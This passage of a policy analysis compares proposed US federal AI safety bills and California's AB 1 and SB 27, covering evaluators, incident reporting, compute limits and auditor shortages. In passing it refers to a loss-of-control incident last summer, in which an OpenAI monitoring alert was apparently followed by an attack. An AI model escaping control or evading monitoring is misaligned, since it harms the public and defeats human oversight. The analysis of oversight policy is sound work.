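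The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding of the three. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal use and release, and models would have to meet government standards. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues note that the government could require companies to set limits on how fast capabilities grow, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Jacobs described the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

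The bill's main weakness is timing. Its emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, those measures would begin on September 1, 2028.

Anthropic's draft bill would require less. Politico published it in October, and The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports the criticism that followed. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A court hearing protects a company from arbitrary decisions, but the government would have to prove the danger, perhaps using evidence that only the company had. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic said was "not precise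 enough" and that it would rewrite.

Most of this year's earlier federal proposals would have limited the states' power to regulate AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws. If that remains true after negotiation, a weak federal disclosure law is much less likely to replace stronger state rules.

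The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in a Congress that Democrats control. SAFE AI is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Whichever bill passed would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

#### In California

Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on December 7, and Attorney General Bonta is a sponsor. The bill would rewrite SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorses it as bringing the law closer to what it should have been.

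The bill would expand the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the kinds of loss of control that occurred last summer. Developers would have 24 hours to report one, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally. California's emergency office could also order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

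If AB 1 had been in force when OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert on June 27, and the alert had counted as an incident, the state would have received a report by June 28. That was 13 days before the attack began, and the emergency office could have ordered OpenAI to stop the test. But the office would still have needed someone who could recognize the danger from the report. OpenAI's on-call staff, who knew far more about the test, decided that it could continue.

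AB 1 strengthens some objections to mandates. A 24-hour deadline will produce reports with mistakes, so the law would work better if companies could send a short notice first and correct it later without penalty. Assessing a model before internal use covers the right period, but companies may start using early versions while training continues. If every new version needed a full assessment, staff would soon rush those too. Mowshowitz also reports that the computing threshold would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, which would bring in smaller developers. The heaviest duties, however, would apply only to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development.

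AB 1's test may suit frontier AI better than SB 53's revenue test. A company that spent $2 billion developing a powerful model and sold nothing would avoid most of the duties under SB 53 but have all of them under AB 1.

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced the same day, is more ambitious. Companies would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. The emergency office could then limit the share that goes to frontier research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Analyzing SB 27* that the bill's highest threshold is $1 billion of research spending in the previous 12 months and that its limits would begin on April 1, 2027. They support the bill and advised the Secure AI Project, one of its sponsors.

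This ties a disclosure directly to a decision, which SB 53 rarely does. But a limit on a share is easier to get around than a limit on an amount. Suppose a company uses 60 of its 100 units of computing power for research, and the state sets a cap of 50%. The company could comply by cutting research to 50 units, or by keeping all 60 and adding 20 units for customers, since 60 is half of 120.

Another rule would make companies wait a set period after last changing a model's weights before using it to automate AI research. If the wait were 30 days, a company that finished a model on May 1 could start using it for that work on May 31. If the company retrained the model on May 20, the wait would start again.

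Other California senators want to go further still. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

White (2026) reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislature won't begin serious work on any of these bills until January 4, 2027. California laws normally take effect the January after they pass, so SB 27 would probably have to pass as an urgency measure to meet its April date. That requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

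#### Finding enough evaluators

All the stronger bills require people who can examine a frontier model and don't work for its developer. Only a few organizations can provide them now. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on private verifiers, SAFE AI on government staff, and AB 1 on state-assigned evaluators, so if several passed, there would be competition for the same people. Other governments may want them too, since Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that dozens of countries favor mandatory audits.

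The shortage of auditors could matter before Congress passes any law. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If companies can meet that deadline only by hiring inexperienced auditors, or by all hiring the same few, legislators will have a reason to phase in their own audit requirements more slowly.
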